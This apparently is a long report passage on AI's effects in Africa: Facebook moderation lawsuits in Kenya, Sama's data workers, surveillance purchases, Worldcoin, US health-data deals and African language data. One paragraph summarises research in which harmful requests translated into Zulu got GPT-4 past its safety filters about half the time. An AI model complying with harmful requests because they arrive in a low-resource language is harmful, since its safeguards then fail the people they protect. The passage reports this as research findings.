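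Meta says that it invests heavily in moderation and works with people who know the local context. In court it has argued mainly that the case doesn't belong in Kenya, because it is not registered there and Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in the United States. The High Court rejected this argument in 2025 because Facebook posts were being reviewed at a centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Meta replied that Sama, the contractor, stopped the work three months later. The judge also found the questions important enough to be heard by a bench of several judges. Moderators at the centre have brought lawsuits of their own.

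The hearing on 12 November 2026 concerned the petitioners' request to add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Almost four years after Meareg sued, no court had decided whether Facebook's ranking contributed to his father's death.

The link between Facebook's ranking system and the attack will be difficult to prove. The posts and the threats under them are on record, but the petitioners must also show that the system spread them to more people than ordinary sharing would have, and that this made the attack more likely. Meta holds most of the data that could settle the first point. The second may be impossible to prove with certainty, because men who lived nearby could have learned who the professor was without Facebook. A court could still find that Meta failed in a duty to reduce a known danger. In 2019, a year before the war, a United Nations expert on free expression urged social media companies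 to set up fast ways for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts.

Meta earns more from advertising when people spend longer on Facebook. Ethiopia probably contributes little of that income, which may help explain why moderation there was weak. The Ethiopians who say they were harmed are seeking redress in Kenya, which is possible only because the company had moderators in Nairobi. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to avoid African courts has a reason to keep moderation work off the continent. The 2022 truce in Tigray has collapsed, so how Facebook ranks posts about the region matters again.

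### Surveillance systems that states buy

A badly designed insurance formula harms people through its mistakes, but a facial recognition system can do more harm when it works well, if the police use it to find protesters.

The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, estimated in *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (2023) that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend more than $1 billion a year on surveillance technology, with Nigeria the largest buyer. Companies in China, Europe, Israel and the United States supply the technology. The total includes phone interception and spyware as well as AI cameras, so it overstates what these governments spend on AI.

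Uganda is an example of how governments can use such systems. Its government bought a camera network from Huawei after a series of murders, including the killing of a senior police officer in 2017. In November 2020, dozens of people died in protests over the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate. The police later said the cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 800 people they had arrested. Some of those people may have committed crimes, and the cameras may well help catch murderers too. But the same police force decides whom to look for, and the people it arrests may never learn that a camera was involved.

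The sellers profited, and a government that wanted to control its opponents also benefited. A Ugandan seeking redress would have to challenge the police over a system whose workings are secret. The Kenyan reporters at least had an Ombudsman who could make SHA disclose its formula.

### Models that work badly for Africans

Some harm comes from tools that nobody in Africa designed or ordered. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models on logic, mathematics and general knowledge in more than fifteen African languages, using human-translated questions. The models did much worse in these languages than in English or French. Some of the larger models improved when software first translated the questions into English, which suggests that part of the problem was understanding the language rather than reasoning.

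GPT-4's safety filters were also weaker in Zulu than in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into several languages. GPT-4 complied with about half of them in Zulu and fewer than 1% in English. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial face analysis software on photographs of politicians, including members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The software got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

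The makers of all these products have since replaced them with much better ones, so the size of today's gap is uncertain. It probably varies between a language like Swahili, which has a fair amount of text online, and one with almost none. The earlier results are still a reason to test a new model in the languages people will use before putting it into a public service.

People who get poor answers in their own language have the least chance of redress, since the model's developer usually owes them nothing beyond its terms of service. A ministry that buys the model for a clinic or benefits office is in a better position because it can write minimum scores for each language into the contract and refuse to pay if the model misses them.

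## What African data workers gain and lose

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, ran the Nairobi office that made it possible for Ethiopians to sue Meta in Kenya. Its staff labelled data for Meta and OpenAI and removed violent posts from Facebook. In April 2026 Sama announced that 1,108 of them would lose their jobs, and by November the company was liquidating. Economists, journalists and judges have all examined Sama, so most of the good evidence about African data work comes from this one company in Nairobi.

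### From the AI company to the worker

Companies such as Meta seldom hire the people who label their data. They contract intermediaries, which find, supervise and pay the workers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the Dutch research centre SOMO counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some contracts pass through a subsidiary in India or the Philippines, or a shell company in a tax haven, before the work reaches the workers.

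Sama, a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, put its workers on a payroll and gave them desks. Outlier, a micro-task platform owned by the American company Scale AI, instead treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them for each task. They can work from home, but they earn nothing when there are no tasks. In March 2024 another Scale AI platform, Remotasks, shut out its Kenyan workers with little explanation, according to the news site Rest of World. Contractors have no right to redundancy pay in such a case. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes how some of the Kenyans who train AI live in Nairobi's slums.

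A long outsourcing chain makes it easy for each company to hold another responsible. After the April redundancies, Meta said Sama was the employer, and Sama said it had followed Kenyan law. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers' Association, told Arends that workers would be paid well and protected from harm if Meta employed them directly.

### What the work involves

A Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace arrived at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan and logged in to attendance software. A second system, run by Meta, recorded her output and her bathroom breaks until she left at 6 a.m. Her colleagues labelled material from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can film whatever the wearer sees. According to the AI Incident Database, workers said they saw nudity, sex and bank cards, sometimes in recordings of people who didn't know about the camera.

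Workers on ChatGPT's filter told TIME magazine in 2023 that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages of text in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the target was 70.

Content moderators look at posts that users have reported and decide whether they break the platform's rules. Moderators in Nairobi said they watched murders, rapes and suicides. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a former university science teacher she calls Wabe. A few weeks into the job, he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows.

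Some recruits didn't know what they had applied for. Sama advertised for "call centre agents", among other titles, according to court filings summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Daniel Motaung, a South African who answered one of these advertisements in 2019, was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, severe depression and anxiety. Sama has called the allegations in his lawsuit inaccurate.

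More than 140 former moderators have been diagnosed with PTSD, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026). The diagnoses are evidence in a lawsuit that about 185 people joined, and people who are ill are more likely to sue. But Sama cut only about 200 jobs when it stopped doing moderation. If nearly all the claimants held those jobs, well over half of Sama's last moderators were ill, even if nobody outside the lawsuit was. The annotators who read graphic text for OpenAI also reported lasting trauma, though no one has published a comparable count for them. Many data workers only label street scenes or product photos, which probably carries much less risk.

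### What the work pays

Grace earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax, or about $1.33 an hour for five eight-hour shifts a week. Arends calls this below subsistence. Moderators, whose work was far more disturbing, started at $1.46 an hour after tax, according to WeeTracker.

These wages look better when compared with the legal minimum. Vota (2026) reports in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that an evaluation of Sama put pay at its Nairobi centre at about $301 a month with benefits, or 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. That implies a minimum of about $120, so even Grace earned nearly twice the minimum. But a worker earning that much may still be unable to cover rent, food and transport in Nairobi.

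Fairwork, a research project at Oxford that scores employers, gave Sama 3 points out of 10 in 2025. Sama got points for pay, conditions and contracts, but none for management or for letting workers organise. It had made or promised 22 changes since its first assessment two years earlier, including higher salary floors and new overtime and leave policies.

What clients paid is usually secret, and Sama never disclosed the value of its contract with Meta. But TIME's 2023 investigation found that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits, and the salaries of team leaders and quality checkers, a reasonable point, since no outsourcing firm can pass on its whole fee. Sama also told a meeting in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years, so it may not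 have been making much money. Much of the gain probably went to the client, which could hardly have had the labelling done at that price at home.

Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the pay by saying that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". She had a point, since some nurses would leave their clinics if labelling paid several times their salary. But this doesn't explain why moderators had too little psychological care, which a client can pay for without raising wages.

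### What a trial found about incomes

The best evidence in favour of these jobs is a randomised controlled trial, described by Vota, that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar ran with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's basic training in AI work. Some got the training and a referral for a job at Sama's centre, some got only the training, and a comparison group got neither.

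Training plus a referral raised average monthly earnings by 37% (60% among women) and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points, compared with the group that got neither. These figures include anyone who was referred but never took a job at Sama, so those who did probably gained more. The gain is larger and better documented than that from any AI tool tested in Kenya, and it supports the argument that being left out of the AI economy can be worse than joining it on poor terms.

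People who got the training but no referral were no better off after two and a half years, so the gain came from the job rather than the skills. This matters because Sama and its donors had promised that workers would learn at Sama, leave for something better within about two years and make room for others. The Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to a wider programme built partly on this idea. Participants who had worked at the centre and left still earned more than the comparison group, which suggests that the experience had some value. But who left wasn't random, and the most capable workers may have been the first to go.

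The result has two other limits. The participants had signed up for training in data work, so the trial can't show what happened to moderators. It also took place while Sama was hiring for a large contract. Later, as Vota points out, more than a thousand people with the same skills had to look for work in the same city at once, and nobody has measured how they did.

Sama's own figures on former workers are much weaker evidence. An outside audit in 2016 found that only 32% of the alumni it sampled had completed the follow-up survey, and those who had found good jobs may have been more willing to answer.

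### How Sama lost its clients

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, which about 1,500 people worked on, and within two years Sama was also moderating Facebook posts. In early 2022 Sama dropped its OpenAI project. Most of the project's roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid tasks, and the rest lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama gave up moderation to focus on labelling.

The labelling for Meta ended after Swedish newspapers revealed in February 2026 what staff were seeing through the smart glasses. Grace says Meta emptied the work queues around midnight on the day of the report, and that managers threatened whoever had leaked the story. On 16 April Sama issued the 1,108 redundancy notices. Sama had tried and failed to keep the contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

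Grace had worked at Sama for over a decade and says the only help it offered was counselling. Kenyan law entitles employees who lose their jobs this way to at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service. If her employment was continuous, that would be about 150,000 shillings (roughly $1,150), or five months' salary. It is unclear from her account whether Sama eventually paid.

Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and selling its assets, and cited lawsuits as a reason (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). The size of its debts to workers isn't public. Sama's secured lenders will probably be paid before any moderators who win damages from it, so the moderators' chances of being paid now depend mostly on Meta.

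### The moderators' lawsuits

Motaung tried to organise a union soon after he joined Sama, and the company fired him. Sama says it fired him because he bullied and coerced colleagues. His dismissal letter said he had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta for forced labour, human trafficking and union busting, and asked that outsourced moderators get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees.

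When Sama stopped moderating content the next year, some foreign moderators lost their permission to work in Kenya along with their jobs. In March 2023, 183 former moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the Luxembourg company that took over the contract. They say that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Two months later, more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first union of content moderators.

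| Case | Who is suing | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung (May 2022) | One former moderator | Forced labour, trafficking, union busting | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| Mass dismissal (March 2023) | About 185 former moderators | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| New suit (2026) | 30 former moderators | Trauma and exploitation | Early stage |

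Most of the argument so far has been about whether Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over Meta. Meta argues, as in the Ethiopian case, that it isn't registered in Kenya, and adds that it never employed the moderators. The moderators' lawyers answer that their clients worked on Facebook's systems while Meta's software tracked their time. Partly for that reason, a judge called Meta the "true employer" in 2023, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian former moderator, found another sign that Meta and Sama worked closely together. When she asked both companies for her personal data, Meta's reply showed that Sama had passed it on without telling her.

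The moderators have won nearly all of these early rulings but gained little from them. In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Facebook to provide psychiatric care. Mediation then failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both older cases could go ahead, but neither had reached trial by March 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates* lists a ruling in favour of 187 moderators but gives no date or terms, so the ruling may be one of these early decisions.

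In the new suit, 30 people are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, or more than 300 years of Grace's salary, though claimants rarely get all they ask for. The $1.6 billion in TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* appears to be a mix-up, since Nothias attributes that sum to the Ethiopian case.

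### Whether lawsuits drove the work away

Kenya's government wants more outsourcing jobs. Officials have celebrated a $10 million pledge from ADEC Innovations, a company based in the Philippines, which the company tied to 2,000 new jobs. Kings Korodi, who organises data workers in Nairobi, told Arends that the hope of such investment makes the state slow to protect workers. People who share the government's aim can now cite Sama's letter as proof that suing employers leads to job losses.

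The order of events gives them only partial support.

| Work that ended | Pressure on the companies at the time | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI labelling, early 2022 | No moderator had sued yet | Sama dropped it |
| Facebook moderation, January 2023 | Motaung's suit, eight months old, and workers organising | Majorel took it over |
| Meta labelling, April 2026 | Two old suits, the smart-glasses report and an official investigation | Meta withdrew it from Sama |

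The moderation contract best fits the claim that legal disputes cost Kenya jobs. TIME reported that Foxglove, a British legal charity that supports the moderators, also thinks Meta dropped Sama because of the dispute, though it blames Meta. But the work didn't leave Africa. By 2025 moderators were reviewing Facebook posts for Majorel in Ghana, and the Guardian reported that they were preparing to sue as well. Kenya may have lost some jobs because its workers went to court, but mostly to Ghana, where workers made the same complaints.

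Bad publicity explains when Meta's last contract with Sama ended much better than Motaung's 2022 lawsuit does. Meta kept Sama's labellers for nearly four years after Motaung sued, and for three years after the mass dismissal case began. If Grace is right, it stopped sending work on the day of the Swedish report. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses, according to HapaKenya (2026), and the contract formally ended about two weeks later.

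Automation probably matters more for the future. WeeTracker reports that Meta has been moving towards automated filtering and cheaper suppliers, which would have reduced the work in Nairobi even without a scandal. AI models can now do much of the simple labelling that people did in 2017, so companies increasingly need human labellers for the difficult cases. This may explain why no other client took on a thousand Sama workers after the queues emptied, though it can't explain why the queues emptied overnight.

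Sama may still be right that the lawsuits contributed to its collapse. Defending several cases for years is expensive, and new clients may have avoided a company that could draw them into lawsuits. But a failing company also has a reason to blame the people suing it, and Sama had just lost the client that supported much of its Nairobi office. Vota argues that Sama depended too heavily on one customer and that its donors never planned for that customer's departure. This explanation fits the collapse better, because the redundancies came seven months before the liquidation.

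None of this shows how many employers stayed out of Kenya because of the cases, since companies seldom announce where they decided not to go. Courts could reduce the risk of employers staying away by ruling quickly, so that investors know what they owe. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, which campaigns on technology and human rights in Africa, wants tighter rules for the whole industry. If every contractor had to pay for counselling and severance, a decent employer wouldn't lose contracts to a worse local one, though it could still lose them to one in another country.

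### What would settle whether the jobs are a net gain

The easiest way to find out whether the jobs had lasting benefits is to follow up with the 1,115 people in Atkin and Schoar's trial. The trial assigned referrals at random, so the groups are still comparable even though Sama has closed. If the people who got referrals still earn more in 2027, the jobs had a lasting benefit. If both groups earn the same, Sama gave its workers a few better years, which is still worthwhile, but the jobs didn't lead to better-paid work.

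Illness caused by the work could outweigh the extra pay. Suppose a worker earned $230 a month at Sama and, as in the trial, this was 37% more than the roughly $168 she would have earned elsewhere. Over 25 months, the average stay in 2020, she would gain about $1,550. Being too ill to work for nine or ten months would cancel that gain, even before counting treatment costs or the harm of the illness itself. To find out how often the work makes people ill, a doctor with no part in the lawsuits would need to examine a random sample of former moderators and annotators, along with people who worked night shifts in ordinary call centres. The results for moderators and annotators should be separate, since one job could easily be a net gain and the other a net loss.

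Platform workers need a separate study, because no trial has followed them and they can lose their income without receiving a redundancy notice. A survey would have to record the hours they spend looking for tasks as well as doing them, or it would overstate their hourly earnings.

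## Who uses African data and what Africans get in return

Data labellers know that they work for the AI industry, but people whose medical records, voices or eye scans end up in AI systems often don't know that they contribute to it. They also earn no wage that could be compared with the profits of the systems' owners.

When a company copies a patient's record, which critics call extraction, the original stays where it was, unlike copper that has been mined. If the patient loses something, it must be something other than the data.

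A person whose record is shared may lose her privacy. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) cites the cybersecurity expert David Gyedu, who points out that a bank can reset a stolen password but nobody can reset an HIV status or an iris pattern. The person may also get no share of the profit if a company sells a product built from her record. She loses control over how the record is used later, because anyone with a copy can use it for purposes she has never heard of.

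An African country can also lose bargaining power when it shares its records. Its government can ask for something in exchange before sharing them, but once a foreign government or company has a copy, the African government can withhold only new records.

Bargaining power also explains why individuals get so little for their data. One person's record hardly improves a model trained on a million, so a company would pay almost nothing for it and would barely notice a refusal. A million people refusing together would be a serious problem for the company, so people who want a good price have to bargain as a group, through a government, a union or a community organisation.

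An extractive data practice is one that leaves people with little say over the use of their data and little in return. Three tests make that definition easier to apply:

- Consent: did the people concerned, or a body entitled to decide for them, understand the use and have a real chance to refuse?
- Return: do those people, and not only their government, get something they would not have had anyway?
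- Continuing say: can they limit later uses, withdraw, or have the data deleted?

### Iris scans in Kenya

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that offers people a digital identity proving they are human. To get one, a person has the unique pattern of their iris scanned by a device called an Orb. The project scanned about 300,000 Kenyans before the authorities suspended it in 2023, according to *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026). Each person got tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($45), according to *Kenya orders WorldCoin to delete biometric data* (Kanali, 2025). That is nearly a quarter of what Grace, the Sama labeller, earned in a month.

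In August 2023, after a complaint from Kenya's data protection commissioner, the High Court ordered Worldcoin to stop processing new scans, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). In a case brought by the Katiba Institute, Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025 that Worldcoin had collected the scans without properly assessing the risks, as Kenyan law requires. She also ruled that consent obtained in exchange for cryptocurrency was invalid and cancelled the project's earlier approvals, according to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*.

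The judge gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion and praised the commissioner's office for making sure the company complied.

Worldcoin lost in court on the question of consent. Payment doesn't always invalidate consent, since medical trials also pay volunteers. But those volunteers get an explanation of the risks that an ethics committee has checked, and Worldcoin had not properly studied the risks it was asking Kenyans to take.

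Most people never get $45 for their data, and someone who needed the money might reasonably have judged a scan harmless. Because the payment came in tokens, people who kept theirs would also gain if the project did well, which is closer to a share of the profit than cash would have been. The payments total about $13.5 million. In July 2026 the project's foundation raised $52.5 million in a single round, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

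Kenyans had little continuing say over their scans until the court took the drastic step of ordering the scans deleted. The order covered everyone, including people who were content with the bargain, because a judge undoing an unlawful collection can't ask 300,000 people what they want. If the project had already used the scans to improve its software, deleting them would not have undone the improvement.

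### Health records in return for aid

In 2025 the United States dismantled USAID, the agency that had paid for much of Africa's treatment for HIV and malaria. It replaced the agency with five-year agreements with individual governments. By July 2026 Washington had signed more than 30 of these worldwide, worth $20 billion in total, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

The agreements call for governments to spend more on health and give the United States access to health data. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reviewed a data agreement with Uganda that gives American officials and their contractors direct access to nine health data systems for seven years. One of the nine manages patients' electronic records, although the agreement limits Uganda to sharing combined figures with personal details removed.

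PEPFAR, the older American HIV programme, kept anonymised data in its own systems, separate from government records. Trump administration officials call that inefficient, and running two systems probably was. But a ministry has less control over its data when it gives someone a login, which lets them look up anything the account allows, than when it chooses what to put in a report.

The terms for using African data vary a good deal, as shown in accounts by ProPublica, You and colleagues, Human Rights Watch (2026) and allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026).

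| Country | What the United States asked for | Notable protection or gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data from national health systems for seven years | Kenyan law prevails in a conflict | High Court voided it in December 2026 |
| Uganda | Direct access to nine data systems for seven years | Personal data only in narrow emergencies, with consent | Signed |
| Nigeria | Disease specimens within five days of a request | A committee must approve each specimen | Signed, lawsuit pending |
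| Rwanda | Data sharing for 25 years | No explicit privacy safeguard for data on abortion rules | Signed |
| Ghana | 25 years of health records | Ten American bodies could use the data without Ghana's prior approval | Refused in April 2026 |

Like Ghana, Zimbabwe refused. It pulled out in February because it would have supplied data and biological samples with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines. Zambia shelved its agreement in May after Washington tied it to a deal on minerals. Zambia appears to have signed since then, as KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), a tracker by an American health policy organisation, covered its agreement in November.

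These refusals suggest that African governments have some choice, but ProPublica reports that the loss of aid is already devastating in the countries that turned the deals down. The Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa thinks the deal exploits his country, but also says that "if you don't take it, you're going to die". A government can hardly consent freely under that pressure, even if accepting is the sensible decision.

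#### Whether anonymous data stays anonymous

The State Department says it receives only the kind of combined, anonymous data that countries have shared for years. Combining data protects patients in a large hospital better than patients in a small clinic. If a table shows that a village clinic saw three pregnant women and that all three have HIV, anyone who reads it and knows the women learns their status. Comparing two tables can also reveal a patient's status when neither table does so alone. If a clinic reports four infections in April and five in May, and only one new patient came in May, a reader who knows who she is can tell that she has HIV.

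AI makes this kind of matching easier because software can compare many tables with other records far faster than a person can. The human rights researcher Shirley Genga notes in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026) that the Kenyan agreement does not mention the problem.

The Kenyan text otherwise protects data better than its reputation suggests. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), who criticise the deal, report in *Health Data Protection and Governance Under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data and that the United States may use it only for the purposes in the agreement. Two of them work for KELIN, a Kenyan health rights organisation. Munga and Mosero write that nothing binding prevents reuse, for example to train AI models. The accounts probably differ because Munga and Mosero mainly describe the original framework, to which the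 governments added a data agreement after a public outcry.

Both sets of critics see oversight as the weak point. Maleche and colleagues describe the result as ownership without control. They find no clear way for Kenya to check what American officials do with the data, and the permitted purposes, which include "surveillance" and "analytics", are so broad that a breach would be hard to recognise.

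#### What the Kenyan court decided

Kenya's High Court suspended the $2.5bn health deal within days of its signing in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal let it proceed in May 2026. On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi voided both the framework and the data agreement. She refused the government a 30-day delay, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). The health minister, Aden Duale, says the government will obey the order while it appeals.

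Nobody normally asks each patient for consent before adding her to a national count of malaria cases, and public health would suffer if they did. Consent for this kind of data has to come from the public as a whole, through parliament or open consultation, and the judge found that it was missing. KELIN's statement on the ruling (2026) gives only this ground, but allAfrica's *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court also found too few safeguards for sensitive medical information. The difference matters because, if the process was the only fault, the government could hold public hearings and sign the same data terms again.

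#### What the patients get back

The United States promised Kenya $1.6 billion over five years, or about $6 a year for each Kenyan. The money pays for HIV drugs and malaria treatment, so patients benefit greatly. The ruling puts that benefit at risk, and Duale has had to urge people to keep taking their medicine.

But the test is whether people get something they would not have had anyway. Before 2025 the United States gave health aid with few conditions. Uganda's aid will fall every year under the new agreement, and by 2030 it will be 45% below its level when Donald Trump returned to office, according to an analysis that ProPublica cites. Ugandans are supplying more data for less money. The American reply is that no country owes another health aid, and that a donor may check how a government spends it. That is a fair reason for audits, but it doesn't explain why Kenya would share data for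 two years after the money stops, or why Rwanda would for 25.

Several governments also agreed to send the United States disease specimens, which companies can use to develop vaccines. Human Rights Watch describes a leaked template under which the United States could pass the specimens to as many as ten American organisations outside government. If one of them develops a product "primarily" from a country's specimens, that country's requests come after American needs, and the United States will make "best efforts" to offer a price no higher than the one it pays itself. Uganda's health ministry might still be unable to afford that price. ProPublica found such wording in five of the six specimen agreements it read. Nigeria got a better deal, with a commitment to priority access and donated products, which shows that the template was open to negotiation. Peter Waiswa of Makerere University in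 Uganda thinks that governments gave up bargaining power by negotiating separately, according to *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power* (2026).

Kenya did keep one useful form of leverage. Under the data agreement, a cut in American funding could lead to restricted access, according to People Daily. This matters because health data goes out of date, so although Kenya can't recall old copies, anyone who wants to follow future outbreaks will need new records.

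### Voices and text in African languages

Language data looks very different, because many of the people who collect it speak the languages and want the tools it makes possible. In 2020 Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, published a study with translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Speakers without formal training in computing translated texts and judged the results, and the network treated them as fellow researchers. They knew what the project was for and gained skills and credit. This case comes closest of those here to passing all three tests.

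Masakhane's early systems relied heavily on religious translations by the Jehovah's Witnesses, because few other publishers put the same text into hundreds of languages. The translators had no part in the decision to use their work. The hosts of the collected translations later withdrew them over copyright.

People who contribute to openly published data also give up control over its later use. On Common Voice, a project of the American non-profit Mozilla, volunteers read sentences aloud so that developers can build speech recognition. Rwandan volunteers made Kinyarwanda one of its largest languages. The project has published the recordings with copyright waived, so anyone, from a university in Kigali to Amazon, can use them free of charge. The volunteers agreed to this, and they benefit if somebody builds a good Kinyarwanda product, but they have no claim on its profits and can't prevent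 uses they dislike, such as software that monitors phone calls.

Some African groups have written licences to keep some control over how their data is used. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria helped to draft the Nwulite Obodo licence, which lets people in Africa and other developing countries use a dataset freely and asks users in richer countries to give something back. A team including researchers from Lelapa, a South African laboratory, wrote the Esethu licence for a collection of isiXhosa speech. Fees from outside companies are meant to pay for more recordings.

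Such a licence can raise money, but it can also deter companies from building products. Suppose ten foreign companies would add Wolof to their voice assistants if the recordings were free, but only two would if each had to pay $20,000. The licence would raise $40,000 for more Wolof recordings, and Wolof speakers would go without eight products. The fee could still be worth charging if those eight would have been poor or expensive, but it could do more harm than good if it kept out the only company that would have built a tool for clinics.

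Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Outsiders can rarely tell which recordings went into a finished model, so a company that ignored the licence might never be caught. Somebody also has to collect the money and decide how to spend it. That is much simpler for a village that records its own dialect than for Hausa speakers, who number in the tens of millions across several countries and have no organisation that can claim to represent them all.

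### The harm from having too little data

The strongest case for collecting more data is that systems work badly for people who are missing from it, as language models did for speakers of African languages and face analysis software did for darker-skinned women. Kenya's health premium formula also relied on a survey with too few people from very poor areas, and the families the survey missed were worse off because no one had collected their data.

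Missing data can also cost lives in an epidemic. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Joe Biden and criticises the new agreements, told ProPublica that fighting Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo requires data and samples from all nine of its neighbours. Five of the nine have no agreement with the United States. Aggrey Aluso of the Resilience Action Network Africa, another critic, calls disease surveillance and laboratories "investments Africa needs".

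Strict rules may also stop the wrong people. Kenya's Digital Health Act requires health data to stay on servers in the country except under certain conditions, according to Munga and Mosero. A ministry can use that rule against a foreign government. But the rule could also stop Penda's AI Consult from sending clinicians' notes to a model that OpenAI runs, depending on what the notes reveal and how officials interpret the exceptions. A large company can pay lawyers to find a legal way to proceed, while a university group with a small grant may drop the project. Masakhane's volunteers lost one of their few large data sources when they lost the religious translations.

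*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Aruleba and colleagues, 2021) is the best reply to the assumption that Africans must choose between protecting data and getting it. Its co-authors include Birhane, who made the argument about algorithmic colonialism. They interviewed African data experts and turned what they heard into stories about fictional characters. The stories show how data sharing goes wrong, which the researchers blame on unequal power, too little effort to build trust, and disregard for local knowledge. Invented characters can't show how common each problem is, but the stories do show people struggling both to get data and to protect it.

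On this view, better protection should produce more data, because people share more with those they trust. Maleche and colleagues make the same argument about patients, who may avoid an HIV test if they fear that the police or an immigration officer will see the result. Nobody has measured how many Kenyans stayed away from clinics because of the American deal, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

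Missing data is therefore a good reason to oppose rules that make every transfer difficult, whoever requests the data, but a much weaker reason to oppose asking for consent or a share of the benefit. The families in Kenya's poorest districts needed a better survey, and the people conducting one could ask for their consent.

### What regulators have enforced

By the end of 2025, 44 African countries had comprehensive data protection laws and 38 had a working authority, according to Genga. Penalties so far range from token sums to one very large fine.

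| Country | Who paid or had to act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2024 | Meta, over WhatsApp users' data | $220 million, from the competition and consumer regulator |
| South Africa, 2023 | The government's own justice department, after a data breach | 5 million rand (about $270,000) |
| Kenya, 2023 | A loan app company that sent people threatening messages | Nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000) |
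| Kenya, 2025 | Worldcoin | Deletion of all its Kenyan biometric data |

A Nigerian tribunal upheld the fine on Meta in 2025. The fine equals only about half a day of the company's 2024 revenue, and the money goes to the state rather than to the people whose data Meta misused. Having to delete data probably worries companies more than a fine, because they lose the data they wanted.

The legal basis for compensating individuals is weaker. Kenya's data protection office had ordered the clinic Nutrihealth to pay 1.25 million shillings (about $9,600) in a dispute over CCTV. In November 2026 the High Court cancelled the award because the clinic had not had a hearing (Rijo 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The complaint goes back to the office in January 2027. The judge also said that Kenya's Data Protection Act gives the office no express power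 to decide damages. If other judges agree, Kenyans who want compensation will have to go to court, which few can afford for a small loss of privacy.

Immaculate Kassait, who led the office for six years, recalls that some institutions answered its first letters by asking "Who are you?" (allAfrica, *Kassait*, 2026). They take it more seriously now. But as she prepared to leave in November 2026, she warned that Kenya struggles to negotiate on equal terms with the foreign companies that hold its data because it depends on their technology and has too few specialists of its own (allAfrica, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

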